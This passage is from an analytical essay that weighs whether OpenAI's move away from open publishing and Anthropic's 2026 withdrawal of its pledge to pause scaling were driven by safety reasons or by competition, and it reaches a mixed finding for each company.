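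OpenAI retreated from open publishing over several years. In its 2018 charter it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for about nine months for fear of misuse, though it described the model's design and gave its size. In 2020 it published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a fair amount about how it had trained the model. The GPT-4 technical report, in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI explained the omission in a single sentence, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications."

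Competition had not appeared beside safety and security in the charter's forecast, and the founding announcement had seemed to exclude that kind of motive. That same week, Sutskever told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly. The technical report did not mention the old policy, so the company's clearest admission that it had changed course came from that interview.

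A changed explanation can be a sign of pretext, but OpenAI's circumstances had changed too. By 2023 it had a for-profit arm, billions of dollars from Microsoft and millions of users, none of which it had when it wrote the charter. The new explanation also made the company look worse, which is unusual for an invented reason.

OpenAI's earlier models are good comparators for testing the safety reason. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but it published the model's number of parameters. It later sold access to GPT-4 while keeping that number secret. Hiding the number does little to stop a criminal who can already use the model, but it denies rivals information they could use to copy it. OpenAI could answer that helping rivals is dangerous if it speeds up a race to build more powerful systems. In that case, secrecy would serve both safety and OpenAI's competitive interest.

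OpenAI partly reversed itself again on August 5, 2025, when it released two language models whose weights anyone can download, its first since GPT-2. It had retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the result still fell below its threshold for high risk. The release fits the safety reason, since the company had tested the model and kept its strongest ones closed. It also fits a competitive motive, since Altman had written in January that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about open models, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek won wide attention with one. OpenAI also kept the new models' training data private.

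Musk's lawsuit was mainly about OpenAI's commitment to its nonprofit mission, not its commitment to publish. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning that mission and profiting from it after he had donated money to OpenAI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives the amount as $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives it as about $44 million. The case made private records public, including Brockman's journal. In an entry from late 2017, Brockman worried that professing commitment to the nonprofit would turn out to be a lie if they converted it into a company a few months later. The entry is evidence about the founders' candor over OpenAI's structure, and only indirectly about why OpenAI stopped publishing.

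After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to find that Musk had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they never got past the first question on the verdict form. They therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust, or whether Musk had lost his right to complain by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* listed both questions as unanswered. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

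The verdict is almost no evidence about OpenAI's honesty. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gave the time limit for suing as three years, and Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024. The jurors must have thought that he knew, or should have known, what he was complaining about by August 2021. That slightly weakens the claim that OpenAI's leaders hid their plans from him, but Musk, as a former co-chair, could have known things that the public did not.

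In OpenAI's defense, it warned in 2018 that it would publish less, its safety worry was sincere and long-standing, and in 2023 it openly gave competition as a reason. The critics' strongest argument is that the founders attracted talent, money and goodwill by promising an openness they privately expected to abandon, and that OpenAI then kept secrets for commercial reasons that its nonprofit form was supposed to remove.

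The finding is *mixed*. Competition was probably a but-for cause of OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, given what Sutskever said and how much OpenAI had published about GPT-3. Safety was probably a real but lesser reason. OpenAI stated both reasons, so its 2023 explanation does not look like a pretext. The founding announcement is more open to criticism because it left out a reservation that Sutskever put in writing three weeks later.

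### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and matched them with safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping the commitment.

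Anthropic acknowledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, that its earlier promise had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The suspect motive is therefore easier to identify than in the other two cases, because Anthropic had ruled out its rivals' behavior as a reason for changing the promise.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the problem is one of collective action, since the danger to the world depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused while careless competitors continued, those competitors would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It said it could not commit to following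 the second list unilaterally.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and by the time they ended the company had stronger models. The company also said that the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some safeguards the highest levels seemed to require might be impossible for one company. The research institute RAND had described the strictest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

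These reasons are specific, and several are checkable, but they do not support the decision equally well. Ambiguous thresholds make it harder to know when to pause, but they could also be a reason to pause sooner, and Anthropic had previously responded to the same ambiguity by adding safeguards as a precaution. Being unable to provide a safeguard is an even weaker reason for dropping the commitment to pause, because the commitment was meant for that situation. Only the argument about rivals explains why Anthropic should not stop when that happens.

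Anthropic admitted the change more fully than Google did, though more clearly in its policy than in its announcement. In the policy, it described the old approach, said it was departing from it and explained why. In the announcement, it frankly described what had failed but did not mention pausing, so a reader could finish it without learning that the best-known commitment was gone. Journalists put it more plainly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause.

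### Did Anthropic's reason stay the same?

The company's emphasis varied with the audience. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. In the policy, rivals matter because they may make the world less safe, whereas "heightened competition" sounds more like a worry about losing customers. The two concerns are compatible, and the executive may just have been summarizing the policy's argument for a reporter. But someone who read only the policy would learn little about the commercial side.

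Otherwise the explanation was stable. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported in June that the company had again warned that slowing down alone could backfire. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, repeats the February explanation almost word for word. Mowshowitz read the October filing as giving investors the same position.

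The filing does show a difference in what the company treats as a problem. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported a warning that models could develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic's old policy committed it to pause in that situation. The 2026 filing described the situation to investors as a risk of accidents, regulation and reputational damage. This is not surprising, since a securities filing has to describe risks to the business, but it shows how much the pause commitment once covered.

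### An escape clause and a conditional promise

Anthropic's supporters deny that it broke an unconditional promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. The writer concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

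The warning helps Anthropic's case because people who read the whole policy had notice. It would help more if the company had said in February that the feared situation had come about. Instead, Anthropic wrote that a world in which one developer pauses while others race ahead had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. A defender would say that changing a rule before it binds is more honest than changing it in the middle of a crisis, and Anthropic did say that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. A critic would say that the company used an exception before it needed one.

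Anthropic's new policy still contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, which help show whether it believes its stated reason. In February it defined these models as able to fit two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it can match them. A company worried only about being undercut by careless rivals would make these promises, while a company that just wanted more freedom would have less reason to make them.

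But the conditions are hard to meet. Suppose that five competitors are close to building such a model, and that each has an 80% chance of being able to show strong safety measures. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five can is only about 33% (0.8⁵). One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough. The old commitment would have mattered most when a rival was both close and careless, and the new policy contains no promise to delay in that situation.

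### Timing and later behavior

On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) said in its log of policy changes that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Critics can reasonably ask whether it removed the commitment because the commitment was about to become hard to keep. The timing is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case about the model's risks, not to pause, and it published a report on those risks anyway. The next threshold was more demanding.

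February 24 was also the day the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum over Claude. The company could hardly have rewritten a long policy that day, and it dated one goal in the accompanying safety plan February 19. The negotiations had started months earlier, so the dates do not rule out that they had some influence on the policy. But the disputed restrictions were not part of the pause commitment, and Anthropic's refusal to drop them is evidence that it would accept a large commercial loss to keep some commitments.

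Anthropic has also worked on the goals that replaced the old requirements. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic sets and grades these goals itself, and one of the first it completed was to launch some research projects, which is easier than making them succeed.

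The thresholds came up again in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quoted a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had told technical readers that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner noted that the statements can both be true, since the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second a single model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had just concluded that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. METR saw extensive private data, the closest equivalent to legal discovery in any of the three cases, but it reviewed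 the risks and not the reasons for the February decision.

Then, on November 30, Anthropic did slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead described a delay to the model's release, with limits on employees' use of the model. Both reported that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

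The delay counts against the prediction that the company would do nothing to interfere much with its business plans, a view that *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz) attributed to many outsiders. It is also hard to square with the argument that a company that pauses alone makes the world less safe. Anthropic can answer that it gave up only the obligation to pause. In April it had added a sentence to the policy saying that it remained free to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing it down. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The six-week delay may not have cost much. Nolan reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

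The company also had a reputation to protect. It had gone public on November 19, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The day before, the signatories of a statement in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) had accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The delay may have been a response to those critics as well as to a real security problem.

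### The finding on Anthropic

Anthropic's best defense is that it explained in detail why it was changing the policy, admitted what had not worked, gave the same reason for months and made new promises consistent with that reason. Its critics' best case is that a commitment to pause regardless of competitors was valuable only if Anthropic kept it under competitive pressure, and that the company withdrew it as its models approached the levels where keeping it would have been most burdensome.

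The finding is *mixed*, as it is for OpenAI. The collective-action argument probably influenced Anthropic's decision. It explains the conditional promises to delay, and it has not shifted as invented reasons often do. Commercial competition probably contributed too, since Anthropic mentioned it to reporters and told investors that it could lose to its rivals. By Anthropic's own account, what its rivals might do was a but-for cause of the decision. The public evidence does not show whether Anthropic would have kept the promise if it had been worried only about the world's safety, not its own position.

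Outsiders can learn more from what Anthropic does when the delay ends. If Amodei is still not satisfied in January and a competitor has released a stronger model by then, extending the delay would be expensive and no written promise would require it. Extending it anyway would make the commercial explanation for February's decision less convincing, while releasing the model with the same problems unsolved would make it more convincing, particularly if Anthropic then gave a new reason.
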